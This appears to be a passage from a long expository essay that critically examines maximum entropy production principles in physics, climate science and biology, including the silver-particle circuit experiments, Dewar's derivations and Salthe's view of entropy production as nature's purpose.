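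This matters for life because sunlight reaches a field at a rate that does not depend on how warm the field is. Kawazura and Yoshida class most natural processes, including the Sun's heating of the atmosphere, as fixed-flow. A convection cell between thermostats, the standard illustration of these theories, is therefore a poor model for a forest. Schneider and Kay's wording fits both conditions better than Swenson's, because convection cells carry more heat down the gradient when the temperatures are fixed and shrink the gradient when the flow is fixed.

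In the hot plasma of fusion machines, however, bands of flow can form across the path of the escaping heat, where they suppress turbulence and act as insulation. If the heating is fixed, these bands make the temperature gradient steeper, contrary to Schneider and Kay's law, and raise entropy production. If the temperatures are fixed instead, the bands lower entropy production.

Attard's more basic objection is that entropy may have no influence on the outcome. Suppose 2 amps flow through two identical resistors side by side, one in a room at 300 K and the other in an oven at 600 K. If temperature does not change their resistance, Ohm's law sends 1 amp through each. This matches neither the split that produces the least entropy, with 0.67 amps through the cooler resistor, nor the split that produces the most, with all 2 amps through it. A defender could count Ohm's law among the constraints,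 but the prediction would then come entirely from Ohm's law.

### The silver-particle experiments

Three physicists at the University of Illinois ran the most direct laboratory test of Swenson's law, reported in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026). They used electrical circuits because a circuit's maximum entropy production is known before the experiment starts. Their test therefore avoids the circular appeal to constraints that hampers tests of the maximum power principle.

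They filled a small glass vial with isopropanol, an alcohol, and mixed in silver flakes or silver nanowires. Two steel needles dipped into the liquid 6 mm apart. A fixed-voltage source fed the needles through a resistor, which limited the current and represented the losses in an energy supply. At first the particles were scattered and almost no current flowed. The electric field then polarised them, so they attracted one another and linked into chains. When a chain bridged the gap, the sample's resistance collapsed. The final drop took less than a thousandth of a second.

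Even with a perfect conductor between the needles, the current could not exceed the source voltage divided by the resistor's resistance. This limits how fast the whole circuit can produce heat, and therefore entropy. At 80 volts with a 500-kilohm resistor, the limit is 12.8 milliwatts of heat, or 0.043 milliwatts per kelvin of entropy production at room temperature. In 21 single-sample runs with flakes, the final current averaged 96.6% of its maximum and ranged from 85.4% to 99.7%. Total entropy production reached the same percentages of its maximum, because it is proportional to the current at a fixed voltage.

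The heat inside the sample followed a different course. The table works it out for the 80-volt circuit, with an illustrative starting resistance.

| Stage | Sample resistance | Heat in whole circuit | Heat inside sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered flakes | 50,000 kΩ | 0.13 mW | 0.13 mW |
| Sample matches resistor | 500 kΩ | 6.4 mW | 3.2 mW |
| Chain at 0.966 of maximum current | 17.6 kΩ | 12.4 mW | 0.42 mW |

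At first, nearly all the source voltage is across the sample, so the sample's heat output rises as its resistance falls. It peaks at Odum and Pinkerton's matched-load point, where the sample's resistance equals the resistor's. After that, the current can at most double while the voltage across the sample drops towards zero, so the sample's heat output falls. A mature chain gives off only about 13% of its peak heat output. The circuit's total heat output keeps rising with the current, but nearly all of it comes from the resistor. The claim that dissipative structures maximise entropy production could therefore hold for the whole circuit without holding for the structure itself.

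Han and colleagues then connected two nominally identical vials side by side behind one resistor. In 14 of 15 runs, only one vial ended with a working chain. In one 80-volt run, the current in the first vial jumped after about 20 seconds, and the current in the second dropped almost to zero and stayed there. The first chain had lowered the voltage across both vials, leaving too little for a chain to form in the second. In the remaining run, at 300 volts, both vials formed chains and carried 54% and 44% of the maximum current. Sometimes the other vial took over partway through a run, as at 130 volts, when the working chain broke after about 140 seconds.

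The winners' current averaged 0.976 of the maximum, counting both vials in the 300-volt run. Han and colleagues suggest that competition may bring the circuit slightly closer to its maximum, but acknowledge that the difference from 0.966 is within the scatter. The difference also depends on which runs are compared, because the competing pairs generally ran at higher voltages. Among runs at 80 to 100 volts with the 500-kilohm resistor, single samples averaged 0.980 and pairs 0.971.

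### What the silver chains show about the law

The figure of 0.966 is not strong support for a law of nature, because it mostly reflects the circuit. The power supply and the resistor set the maximum current, and any object with a much lower resistance than the resistor will let nearly that much through. A paper clip across the needles would give a figure above 0.999. With a 500-ohm resistor and the chain still at 17.6 kilohms, the current would have reached only about 3% of the maximum. The more important finding is that scattered particles assemble themselves into a good conductor, and electrical attraction explains this.

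The average also excludes samples that failed to form a chain, because the table of single-sample results lists only those that succeeded. In the failed samples, the silver sank to the bottom before a chain could form, even under nominally the same conditions. In one successful run with nanowires, the sample's resistance fell to about that of the resistor and stayed near that level until the measurement ended at 5,000 seconds, which left the whole circuit at roughly half its maximum.

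Han and colleagues conclude that Swenson's law is probabilistic. Doubling the voltage shortened the wait for a nanowire chain to form about a hundredfold, but at any one voltage the wait could vary by nearly as much. A probabilistic law can still be a good one if the probabilities can be derived from it, but the experimenters got their formula for the waiting time by fitting it to their measurements, not from Swenson's law.

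The competition between vials is better evidence for Swenson's version than for the steady-state one. Two chains would conduct better than one, so both should form if the system is heading for the highest final entropy production, but usually only one formed. However, the expected gain from a second chain is under 2% of the ceiling, and a defender of the steady-state principle could reply that two chains are not stable at ordinary voltages.

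A constant-current supply would test the law more sharply, because the reported experiments all used a fixed voltage. Han and colleagues describe the law as favouring paths that minimise the potential or maximise entropy at the fastest rate. With a fixed-voltage supply, a new chain lowers the voltage across the sample and raises the circuit's total entropy production. With a constant-current supply, a new chain would lower both. If chains still formed, as Lyon's account of the metal spheres suggests they would, it would be more accurate to say that such systems tend towards lower resistance.

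Han and colleagues present natural selection as a special case of this physical selection, and they extend the law to the growth of civilisations along the Kardashev scale. Their vials do have random variation and a shared, limited resource, and the winner deprives its rival of that resource much as a tall tree shades a seedling. But a silver chain leaves no offspring that inherit its shape, so improvements cannot build up over generations as they do in Darwin's theory. The experiment also did not establish that the more efficient chain wins, because the vials were as alike as the experimenters could make them and the winner was usually the one whose chain formed first. Separating speed from efficiency would require testing a mixture that forms a chain quickly but conducts poorly against one that forms a chain slowly but conducts well.

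## Attempts to prove that nature maximises entropy production, from 1975

Physicists have tried harder to prove the steady-state principle than to prove Swenson's law. This principle, known as the maximum entropy production principle, holds that a driven system with many possible steady states settles in the one that produces entropy fastest. It came from climate science, and for a few years it seemed to have a striking success and a proof.

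In 1975 the Australian atmospheric scientist Garth Paltridge published a climate model that left out the detailed dynamics of winds and ocean currents. He divided the Earth into zones and required each one to balance the energy it gained and lost. Many climates met that requirement, because air and water could carry more or less heat from the tropics towards the poles. Paltridge found that the model agreed well with the real climate if he chose the heat flow that produced entropy fastest. Lorenz (2025) writes in *The Lucky Engine* that Paltridge found this more or less by trial and error.

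Jupp and Cox (2010) note in *MEP and planetary climates* that the model reproduced the fall in temperature from equator to pole and the large-scale pattern of cloud. But it also relied on assumptions, unrelated to the principle, about how heat moves upwards through the air. *Extremal principle of entropy production in the climate system*, a later analysis of the same model, obtained feasible climates by *minimising* the part of entropy production that comes from radiation. A realistic result was therefore weaker evidence for a maximum than it first appeared.

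### The two-box model

In 2001 the planetary scientist Ralph Lorenz and three colleagues reduced the idea to a model with two boxes, a warm one near the equator and a cold one near the pole. Each box absorbs sunlight at a rate I and emits infrared radiation at a rate A + BT, where T is its temperature and A and B are constants. Heat flows from the warm box to the cold one at a rate F. In a steady state,

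I_warm − F = A + B × T_warm,

I_cold + F = A + B × T_cold.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the temperature difference:

ΔT = (I_warm − I_cold − 2F)/B.

With no flow, the difference has its largest value, ΔT₀ = (I_warm − I_cold)/B. The flow can then be written as F = B(ΔT₀ − ΔT)/2, and the formula for the leaking house gives

entropy production rate = F × (1/T_cold − 1/T_warm) ≈ B(ΔT₀ − ΔT)ΔT/(2T²),

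where T is the average temperature. This is zero when no heat flows, and zero again when so much flows that the boxes reach the same temperature. In between, it depends on the product of ΔT₀ − ΔT and ΔT. Those two numbers always add up to ΔT₀, so their product is largest when they are equal, which means that the temperature difference is half its no-flow value.

The table uses Jupp and Cox's figures for the Earth, in which the warm box absorbs 102.2 watts per square metre more than the cold one and B is 3.11 watts per square metre per degree.

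| Heat flow (W/m²) | Temperature difference | Entropy production (mW/K per m² of warm box) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9 K | 0 |
| 12.8 | 24.6 K | 3.5 |
| 25.6 | 16.4 K | 4.6 |
| 38.3 | 8.2 K | 3.5 |
| 51.1 | 0 K | 0 |

The peak is broad. Any temperature difference between about 8 and 25 degrees gives at least three quarters of the maximum, so knowing that a planet is "near" maximum entropy production is not very informative. The temperature difference itself is a sharper test.

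Entropy production at the peak, averaged over both boxes, is also only about 2.3 milliwatts per kelvin per square metre, less than 0.2% of the planetary total that Gibbins and Haigh calculated with radiation included. Lorenz points out that the most power a perfect engine could extract from the flow, F × ΔT/T_warm, peaks at almost the same flow. If the Earth sits at the peak, that supports a principle of maximum power just as well as one of maximum entropy production.

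### Earth, Mars and Titan

The two-box model attracted attention because it seemed to work on other worlds. Titan, Saturn's largest moon, is small, turns slowly and has a denser atmosphere than Earth's, which should all help its winds even out the temperature. The conventional estimate of the temperature difference between low and high latitudes was about 0.01 degrees. *Latitudinal Temperature Contrasts on Titan and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* (Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues, 2000) reported that Voyager 1 measurements indicated a difference of about 3 degrees. With Jupp and Cox's figures for Titan, entropy production peaks at a difference of about 5.5 degrees. That is nearly twice the measured value, but the conventional estimate is too low by a factor of 300.

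The same calculation gives 14 degrees for Mars. In *Titan, Mars and Earth*, Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues (2001) found that the usual assumption, that heat transport is proportional to atmospheric pressure, is wrong by orders of magnitude there too. The Martian evidence is more ambiguous, however, because carbon dioxide freezes out of the air at the winter pole and holds the temperature near 150 K. A model that includes this effect can largely reproduce the planet's climate with very little heat transport.

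Venus seems to fit the principle less well. According to Jupp and Cox's figures, entropy production would be highest with a temperature difference of 43 degrees between equator and pole, but the planet's massive atmosphere keeps its surface temperature almost uniform.

Meteorologists had objected since 1976 that these calculations leave out the planet's rotation. Rotation deflects winds sideways, so faster rotation should make it harder for winds to carry heat towards the poles. A thin atmosphere should also carry less heat than a thick one. But at maximum entropy production, the heat carried per degree of temperature difference is always B/2, which depends only on how the planet radiates.

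Jupp and Cox answered by adding wind, friction and rotation to the two boxes. They found that these factors limit how much heat an atmosphere can carry. The atmospheres of Earth, Venus and Titan can carry enough to reach the maximum, and that of Mars barely can, so the limit doesn't change the calculated peak for any of them. It would change the peak for a planet with a much weaker atmosphere.

This explains how the calculation can omit rotation, but not why an atmosphere that could reach the maximum would settle there. In Jupp and Cox's own model of the Earth, for example, entropy production peaks when the drag coefficient, a measure of friction between air and ground, is about 0.002 or about 30. An earlier, far more detailed simulation had found the maximum at the Earth's actual friction, which corresponds to a coefficient of around 0.1. In Jupp and Cox's model, entropy production is near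 a local minimum at that value.

### How a minimum and a maximum can both be true

Prigogine had meanwhile popularised a theorem of *minimum* entropy production. It applies close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, as current is proportional to voltage. If some of the forces are fixed and the others can adjust, the system settles in the state that produces the least entropy.

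The Belgian physicist Stijn Bruers, in *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles*, illustrates the theorem with two resistors in series. Suppose a 10-volt battery drives resistors of 2 and 3 ohms, both at room temperature, and small capacitors let the voltage at the point between them shift briefly. If each resistor starts with 5 volts across it, they give off 12.5 and 8.3 watts of heat, or 20.8 in total. The currents through them are then unequal, so charge builds up between them until the voltages across them reach 4 and 6. The current is now 2 amps through both, and the total is 20 watts, the least that any division of the 10 volts allows.

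Even for circuits, the theorem holds only when the resistors have nearly equal temperatures, and Landauer showed that it fails for a resistor in series with a coil.

Paltridge instead assumed a steady state from the outset and varied how easily the atmosphere conducts heat. In the circuit, that means keeping the battery and the 2-ohm resistor, which represents the planet's radiation, and varying the other resistor, which represents its atmosphere. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (Bruers, 2007) shows that the entropy production of the varied resistor then peaks when its resistance equals that of the fixed one. This is Odum and Pinkerton's matched load again. Here it occurs at 2 ohms, where the second resistor gives off 12.5 watts.

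| Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battery and both resistances | How the voltage divides | The steady state gives off the least heat, 20 W |
| Battery, first resistance and steady state | Second resistance | Heat in the second resistor peaks at 2 ohms, at 12.5 W |
| Battery, first resistance and steady state | Second resistance | Heat in the whole circuit peaks at 0 ohms, at 50 W |

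All three results are true. The minimum comes from comparing ways to divide the voltage between two fixed resistors. Both maxima come from comparing different values of the second resistor, and they fall at different values because one counts the heat from that resistor alone and the other counts the heat from the whole circuit. Only the minimum describes something the circuit does by itself, since a 3-ohm resistor does not drift towards 2 ohms. To settle at a maximum, a system must be able to change its own conductance, as a turbulent atmosphere can, and something must make it stop at the value that gives the maximum. A proof of Paltridge's principle would have to show what makes it stop there.

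### Dewar's derivations of 2003 and 2005

Roderick Dewar, then at a French agricultural research institute, looked for a statistical reason why nature would maximise entropy production. Dewar (2003), in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, extended Jaynes's rule for reasoning from incomplete information to systems with energy flowing through them. The state of a system at a single moment doesn't describe a flow, so he assigned probabilities to histories, each of which specifies what every particle does over a period τ.

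Dewar first chose the most spread-out set of probabilities compatible with the energy and matter present at the start and the average flows across the boundary. When he also imposed conservation of energy and matter, the probability of each history turned out to depend on its entropy production rate σ:

probability of a history ∝ exp(τσ/2k),

apart from a term for its start and end. A history that produces entropy is therefore more likely than the same history run backwards, by a factor of exp(τσ/k). If τσ/k is 10, the factor is about 22,000. This is a version of the fluctuation theorem, which other physicists had derived separately and tested in the laboratory. It explains why nobody sees tea warm itself.

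So far the calculation compares a history with its reverse, but to show that entropy production is maximised, Dewar had to compare different steady states. He let the flows vary, subject only to the external conditions and the requirement of a steady state, and looked for the flows that the greatest number of histories could produce. Assuming that this number grows with entropy production, he concluded that the most probable steady state is the one that produces entropy fastest.

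In 2005 he published two further derivations. One combined the fluctuation theorem with an approximation for how flows scatter around their average, and the other, in an appendix, assumed that total entropy production has an upper limit. Paltridge, Farquhar and Cuntz (2007), in *Maximum entropy production, cloud feedback, and climate change*, called his work a proof and updated the climate model of the 1970s.

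### The faults in the derivations

Bruers tested the reasoning on a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which a fixed amount of something passes between sites at each moment, in a random direction. Over ten moments, a balanced exchange, with five transfers each way, can happen in 252 orders, while a strong flow, with nine transfers forward and one back, can happen in only ten. So near equilibrium the number of histories falls as entropy production rises, the opposite of what Dewar's 2003 argument requires, and his procedure yields Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production.

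The main derivation of 2005 has a different problem. Its approximation holds only for flows close to the average, but the fluctuation theorem compares each flow with its exact reverse. A flow and its reverse can both be close to the average only if the average is nearly zero, so the argument works only near equilibrium. But supporters most wanted to apply the principle to systems far from equilibrium, such as storms and organisms.

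Bruers questioned the appendix's choice of constraints but left open whether its argument could be repaired. Even if the argument were sound, it would not establish Paltridge's principle, because it concerns total entropy production, which in the two-resistor circuit is highest at 0 ohms. Bruers concluded that Paltridge's version remained an unproven hypothesis.

In the same year, Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker reported an error that invalidates the 2005 derivation far from equilibrium. Even sympathetic researchers accepted that the proof had failed. Ou (2013), who uses the principle in climate theory, acknowledges that Grinstein and Linsker faulted the derivation, but keeps Dewar's idea that turbulence makes the details unknowable.

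Dewar and Maritan (2011), in *The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem*, conceded that others had "rightly criticised" the earlier arguments "on technical grounds". Their new argument was based on counting the surroundings in which a steady state could exist. A state that produces entropy at rate σ for a time τ is compatible with exp(τσ/k) different histories of its surroundings. If every such history is equally likely, the state with the highest entropy production is by far the most probable.

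Dewar and Maritan called this argument heuristic. It depends heavily on the assumption that the environment is drawn at random from everything the external conditions allow, which is not true of real environments. It also requires a boundary between the system and its environment, and Dewar and Maritan described where to draw it as an outstanding issue.

### A rule of inference that is hard to refute

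By then Dewar had also changed what he claimed for the principle. In a 2009 paper subtitled "Don't shoot the messenger", he presented maximum entropy production as an inference algorithm that uses limited knowledge to turn physical assumptions into predictions. On this view, if a prediction fails, the researcher has left out something that matters. Dewar had already written in 2003 that failures of Jaynes's method are informative because they reveal missing constraints.

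This makes the principle easier to defend but less interesting to anyone who wants a law of nature. Suppose someone uses it to predict a temperature difference of 43 degrees on Venus and finds almost none. They can conclude that their model omitted some feature of the atmosphere, add it and try again. A single observation can refute only the combination of the rule and a list of assumptions fixed in advance, though a record of such predictions could show whether the rule is useful.

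Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, maintain that the principle is physical and propose a way to refute it by measuring entropy production when a complex system switches from one pattern to another. If the most probable new state is the one with the least entropy production, the principle is false. This is a real test, though its strength depends on which systems count as complex. They also cite the rapid growth in successful applications as the best evidence for the principle, but this is weak evidence without a count of the failures.

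If the principle only describes how to guess well, it may help someone predict what an ecosystem will do, but it cannot be the reason the ecosystem exists.

### Ziegler's principle

Martyushev and Seleznev defend a narrower claim that the engineer Hans Ziegler made earlier. Ziegler's principle predicts the flows that result from given driving forces. Among all sets of flows for which the entropy produced equals the sum of each force times its flow, it predicts the set that produces the most entropy. For a 5-ohm resistor with 10 volts across it, the heat given off, 5I², must equal the power supplied, 10I, so the current I can be 0 or 2 amps. The principle predicts 2 amps because that gives more heat, and Ohm's law predicts the same current.

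Polettini (2018), in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*, confirms that the principle holds near equilibrium, where it correctly implies that two linked flows influence each other symmetrically, but finds that it fails further away. One of his examples has two unconnected pipes, one with smooth flow, where the pressure loss is proportional to the flow, and one with turbulent flow, where it is proportional to the square of the flow. If every constant and both flows equal 1, each pressure loss should also be 1, but Ziegler's principle gives 0.8 and 1.2. It also wrongly predicts that changing the flow in one pipe would alter the pressure loss in the other.

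Martyushev and Seleznev would exclude this example. They accept five restrictions on Ziegler's principle:

- It determines only the relation between forces and flows, so it implies nothing about whether a system's entropy production will rise or fall over time.
- It applies locally, to regions small enough to be almost in equilibrium.
- Entropy production must be a known function of the flows, and must vary with them.
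- The processes involved must influence one another, which rules out the two pipes.
- Each set of forces must correspond to exactly one set of flows, which rules out the switch from smooth to turbulent flow.

Polettini's other counterexample, a system that jumps at random between three linked states, is harder to dismiss because its currents do affect one another. Martyushev and Seleznev might still exclude it, because they say the principle need not apply to networks of reactions whose rates are known and unchanging. But those are the systems where anyone can calculate the right answer without using the principle. If the principle applies only where such a calculation is impossible, it is much harder to check.

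The restrictions also leave Paltridge's result unexplained, because he maximised entropy production over the whole planet. Martyushev and Seleznev suggest that his model worked because its flows were nearly proportional to its forces, but admit they have no final answer. They still propose a generalised principle, without the fifth restriction, for systems as different as growing crystals, organisms and economies. They call even Ziegler's version a working hypothesis for flows that are not proportional to forces.

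### The question in 2025 and 2026

The dispute remains open. Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, studied systems that jump between states at fixed rates, some of them driven by an outside source of energy, as ATP drives reactions in a cell. They compared how much entropy each system produces in its steady state with how much it would produce under every other probability distribution over the same states. In general, the steady state produced neither the most entropy nor the least. The distribution that produces the most cannot be a steady state, because it requires some states to start empty, and the rate of entropy production is infinite as they begin to fill.

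The steady state came close to minimum entropy production in large networks where most states connect directly to most others, and less close in sparse networks. Like Prigogine, Ray and Boyd held the rates fixed and varied the state of the system, so their finding does not contradict Paltridge, who varied the conductance. But it is evidence against any claim that driven systems in general move towards maximum entropy production.

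Lorenz, whose two-box model did much to revive the principle, wrote in 2025 that it had "yet to find a secure footing". He proposes a new explanation, based on the many ways a planet moves heat, from large circulations with little friction to small eddies with a lot. With only one kind of flow, the work heat provides would balance the work friction consumes at maximum entropy production only by chance. With several kinds, many combinations balance, and Lorenz counted more of them near the maximum than far from it. An atmosphere that wanders among these combinations would therefore usually be near the maximum, even with no mechanism that selects it.

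This mechanism is more plausible than Dewar's, because it specifies what can vary and requires at least one kind of flow with low enough friction. But the count treats all the listed combinations as equally likely, while a real atmosphere may spend most of its time in a few of them. Lorenz also calls the range of flows in one of his examples entirely arbitrary.

Han and colleagues, who support Swenson's law and carried out the silver-particle experiments, also wrote in 2026 that entropy production maximisation is "not generally accepted". They blame conflicting formulations, a shortage of precise experiments, and authors who do not specify whether they mean the entropy produced in the system, in its energy supply or in both.

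### Applying the principle to life

Some researchers still apply the principle to life. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (2025) holds that a system far from equilibrium stabilises whichever possible structure produces the most entropy, and that the birth and early evolution of life should follow the same rule. Even if the rule held for convection, applying it to life would need a separate argument, because organisms inherit traits and natural selection preserves whatever helps them reproduce.

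*It is not the entropy you produce, rather, how you produce it* (Volk and Pauluis, 2010) used a thought experiment to show that living parts of a system can evolve to raise or lower its entropy production. Plant colour illustrates this. In a cold place, a dark plant may grow better because it absorbs more sunlight, and as it spreads, the ground produces more entropy. In a hot desert, a plant with pale, reflective leaves may survive better, and as it spreads, the ground produces less entropy. Selection favours each plant because it does better in its environment, regardless of how it changes entropy production.

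Volk and Pauluis also compared a dry atmosphere with a humid one. The two can produce entropy at the same rate but dissipate energy in very different ways, and much more of the humid atmosphere's entropy comes from evaporation and mixing. A correct prediction of total entropy production would therefore leave most of biologists' questions unanswered, including which organisms exist and what they do.

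Lineweaver now defends a bold version of the idea, but soon after Dewar's first paper he argued in *Cosmological and Biological Reproducibility* that the principle applies only to reproducible structures, because Dewar's reasoning concerns behaviour that recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the universe started again, stars, planets and hurricanes would form again, but parrots and HIV probably would not. Nobody knows whether life would, and Lineweaver wrote that the principle cannot be applied to the origin of life until someone does. It therefore gives no independent reason to expect life on other planets.

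Lineweaver also accepted that life might lower a planet's entropy production. He saw another difficulty, which was that organisms can change the constraints they live under by discovering a new source of energy, whereas a convection cell cannot alter the plates that heat it. He suggested that lifeless structures reach stable maxima while life reaches temporary ones, each lasting until evolution finds something else to use. If so, the principle would not predict what evolution finds next, or when.

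Lineweaver proposed using bacteria to investigate whether nature maximises entropy production. Experimenters can keep separate populations under identical conditions for thousands of generations, see which adaptations appear in all of them, and measure the entropy of the nutrients going in and the waste coming out. Even if entropy production rose in every population, experimenters would still have to rule out Lotka's simpler explanation, that bacteria that capture more of the available food leave more descendants.

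## Entropy production as nature's purpose: Salthe and his critics, 1993 to 2010

Even a proven law that nature maximises entropy production would only describe a tendency. The American biologist Stanley Salthe argued most explicitly that producing entropy is also a purpose. He set out his view of final causes in a 1993 book and developed it over the next two decades, concluding that organisms exist, at the most basic level, to help the universe use up its energy gradients.

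The heart is a good test of this view because it both pumps blood and makes heat. A resting heart uses several watts of chemical energy. About one watt pushes blood round the body, and the rest immediately becomes heat in the heart muscle. Friction in the blood vessels then turns the pumping work into heat too. Most people would say that the heart is for pumping and that the heat is a by-product. On Salthe's view, pumping is a real function, but it serves entropy production.

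### From tendency to purpose

In *Maximum Power and Maximum Entropy Production*, Salthe (2010) treats a final cause as an answer to why something happens, rather than where or how. He notes that biologists already give such answers when they assume that an organism acts in order to survive and reproduce, a habit he traces to Immanuel Kant. He then widens the definition to cover lifeless things, so that an event has a final cause if it helps bring about some general condition, whether or not anyone wants that condition.

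This allows him to nest three kinds of finality:

{propensity {function {purpose}}}

Every purpose is a kind of function, and every function is a kind of propensity, or tendency. The cooling of tea is only a propensity. The pumping of a heart is both a propensity and a function, and a runner's plan to strengthen her heart is all three.

Salthe adapted this scheme partly from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, whose distinctions were sharper. The web page *teleological and teleonomic newer* (2006) gives Mayr's definitions. A teleomatic process reaches its end simply by following natural laws, as when a red-hot iron bar cools or a rock falls. A teleonomic process is guided by a program, such as the genetic instructions for growing an embryo's heart. Mayr listed the second law among the laws behind teleomatic processes, so for him the heart's loss of heat only appears goal-directed, while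 its growth really is.

In Salthe's nesting, every purpose is a tendency, but a tendency need not be a purpose, so the nesting doesn't turn the escape of heat into a purpose either. Salthe and Fuhrman (2005) accept this in *The Cosmic Bellows*, writing that nature has no purposes in the full sense, only the vague tendencies from which purposes later developed. The claim that entropy production is a final cause is therefore weaker than it sounds, because Salthe's definition of a final cause includes tendencies.

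### Why organisms would serve the universe

Salthe argues that since the Big Bang the universe has expanded too fast for its matter and energy to spread out evenly, so it remains far from equilibrium, with matter clumped into stars and planets. He treats the second law as the universe's tendency to return to equilibrium. Every irreversible event produces entropy and so contributes to that return. Hurricanes and organisms contribute more than slow conduction would, and organisms can also reach gradients that hurricanes cannot, such as the energy in buried oil.

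Salthe (2005) adds in *Energy and Semiotics* that work typically wastes at least half the energy in a gradient, and that hurried work wastes more. He concludes that the second law is the "ultimate final cause" of an organism's activity, whatever the organism is trying to achieve.

Salthe also distinguishes organisms from storms. In his account, the energy flow in a tornado functions to use up a gradient, and the funnel is a means to that end. The energy flow in an organism also functions to preserve the organism, but Salthe treats this as part of the older function of using up gradients. On this view, a heart pumps to keep an animal alive, and the animal lives to use up gradients.

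The argument requires the universe to be an isolated system with a well-defined entropy, which many physicists doubt. It also relies on the unproven maximum entropy production principle to explain why living things should produce entropy quickly.

### The survival clause

In Salthe's version of the principle, a system that can take several forms will tend to take, or keep returning to, one that maximises the entropy it produces from its gradients, "to a degree consistent with that system's survival". Some such limit is necessary because an animal that burned its food as fast as possible would explode. Salthe and Fuhrman argue that slower burning compensates by letting organisms use weaker gradients than an explosion could and break them down more completely into heat.

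Like Lotka's unspecified constraints, the survival clause can fit any result unless someone lists in advance the states in which an organism could survive. Suppose a resting person's heart beats 60 times a minute, although it could beat 90 times all afternoon without harm. The faster heart would produce more entropy, so the principle appears to fail, but a defender can reply that a permanently faster heart would wear out sooner.

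Salthe and Fuhrman make the principle still harder to refute by counting both the speed and the completeness of dissipation, and they say one kind of system rarely does equally well at both. A shark that tears at its prey and leaves scraps dissipates energy quickly, while the bacteria that finish the scraps dissipate it more completely. Almost any organism that feeds can therefore fit the principle by meeting one standard or the other.

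Ageing also seems to contradict the principle, because an organism's energy use per kilogram falls over its life. Salthe instead suggests that organisms begin to fail when they contribute less to the universe's entropy production.

Salthe makes one prediction that could fail more easily. He expects living things to work faster than the rate that gives maximum power, because they often have to flee, fight, compete or heal. Animals that habitually foraged below that rate would count against him. However, he expects resting animals to be near their maximum efficiency, and many animals, including lions, rest for most of the day.

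### Natural philosophy as mythmaking

Salthe and Fuhrman might not have regarded this as a serious fault, because they called their account a myth, meaning a story that helps people to judge other things but is not itself open to judgement. They thought the task of natural philosophy was to turn scientific knowledge into such a story, so that people could find their place in the world. Their answer to "Why are we here?" is that the universe needs our services to reach equilibrium. They said natural selection also works as a myth when a biologist assumes that it produced every adaptation and never tests the assumption.

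Their essay ends by calling for a moderate civilisation that stops growing, which they describe as opposition to a law of nature. They did not want people to try harder to fulfil the second law. Zimmerman (2010), in *The Final Cause of Cosmic Development*, reports that Salthe meant the myth partly as irony, hoping to paint "such a horrid picture" that people would ask whether science really implied it.

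Zimmerman thinks that such large stories cannot be judged true or false. That may be so when they serve as guides to life, but Salthe's story also contains factual claims, including that living things exist because they produce entropy. If the story cannot be tested, it cannot be evidence for those claims.

### Do the laws of motion have aims?

Salthe's broadest argument is that all variational principles are "finalistic in form". A variational principle identifies what actually happens by comparing it with alternatives. The most famous is the principle of least action, which seems to make an object's path depend on where it will end up.

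Suppose someone tosses a 100-gram apple straight up and catches it at the same height one second later. The action of a possible path is

S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt,

added up over the whole second. If the apple stayed in the hand, its action would be zero. If it followed a smooth arc that peaked at 2.45 metres, the action would be zero again. An arc that peaked at about 1.2 metres gives −0.40 joule-seconds, the lowest value, and that is the path the apple takes. It is tempting to say that the apple takes this path in order to minimise its action.

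The same law can take a form that never mentions the end. Change the height x at each moment by a small amount δx, leaving the start and finish alone. After integration by parts, the change in the action is

δS = −∫ (m × acceleration + m × g) δx dt,

where m is the apple's mass and g is the strength of gravity. On the actual path, this must be zero for every possible δx, so the bracket must be zero at every moment. The acceleration is therefore −g, which is Newton's law. An apple that leaves the hand at 4.9 metres per second loses 9.8 metres per second of upward speed each second. It rises 1.2 metres and returns on time, without any reference to the catch.

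Terekhovich (2015) writes in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* that most modern physicists regard least action as only an equivalent mathematical description of motion. Horowitz and Rothkopf (2026) object in *Hamilton Revised* that the textbook derivation fixes the particle's final position, which nobody knows at the start of a real experiment. They use quantum mechanics to derive a version of the principle that requires only the initial position and momentum.

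The best reply, which Terekhovich makes, is that Newton's equations also follow from least action, so deriving one from the other does not establish which is more fundamental. Leibniz held a similar view. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes his claim that every fact can be explained in two ways, through efficient causes, which bring things about, and through final causes.

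At most, this reply makes a teleological reading permissible, but it gives no reason to prefer one. Terekhovich also notes that the action is sometimes a maximum, which led William Rowan Hamilton, who gave the principle its modern form, to reject the idea that nature is economical. Least action is also a poor model for the purpose Salthe attributes to nature, because its standard form applies only to systems without friction, and a tossed apple treated this way produces no entropy.

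### Aim or by-product?

The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz objected more directly in an exchange with Salthe on an academic mailing list. He held that entropy production is "accidental" to real processes. Every real process produces entropy, including the decay of a stopped heart, so we cannot learn what hearts are for from the fact that they produce it.

Salthe (2005) replied in *Economic Networks*, again appealing to inefficiency. He argued that because more of the available energy usually goes into entropy than into useful work, it is legitimate to say that whatever happens does so in order to produce entropy. But a by-product is not an aim just because it is large. A steam engine may waste 90% of its fuel's energy and an electric motor only 10% of its electricity, yet the purpose of both can be to turn the same wheel.

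A damaged heart shows the difference more clearly. Suppose a healthy heart uses 6 watts, and one with a leaky valve uses 8 watts to deliver the same flow because it has to pump some of the blood twice. At body temperature, the damaged heart produces entropy at about 0.026 watts per kelvin, compared with 0.019 for the healthy one. A doctor would say the damaged heart works worse, but if a heart's basic purpose were to produce entropy, it would be working better, at least until it failed.

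Salthe could make a stronger reply, that ordered structures arise *because* they speed up dissipation. Entropy production would then help explain why the structures exist, rather than being a mere by-product of them. This is the right kind of claim, but the evidence for it is weak. Convection cells form even when the heat supply is fixed, in which case they lower entropy production.

### What natural selection explains

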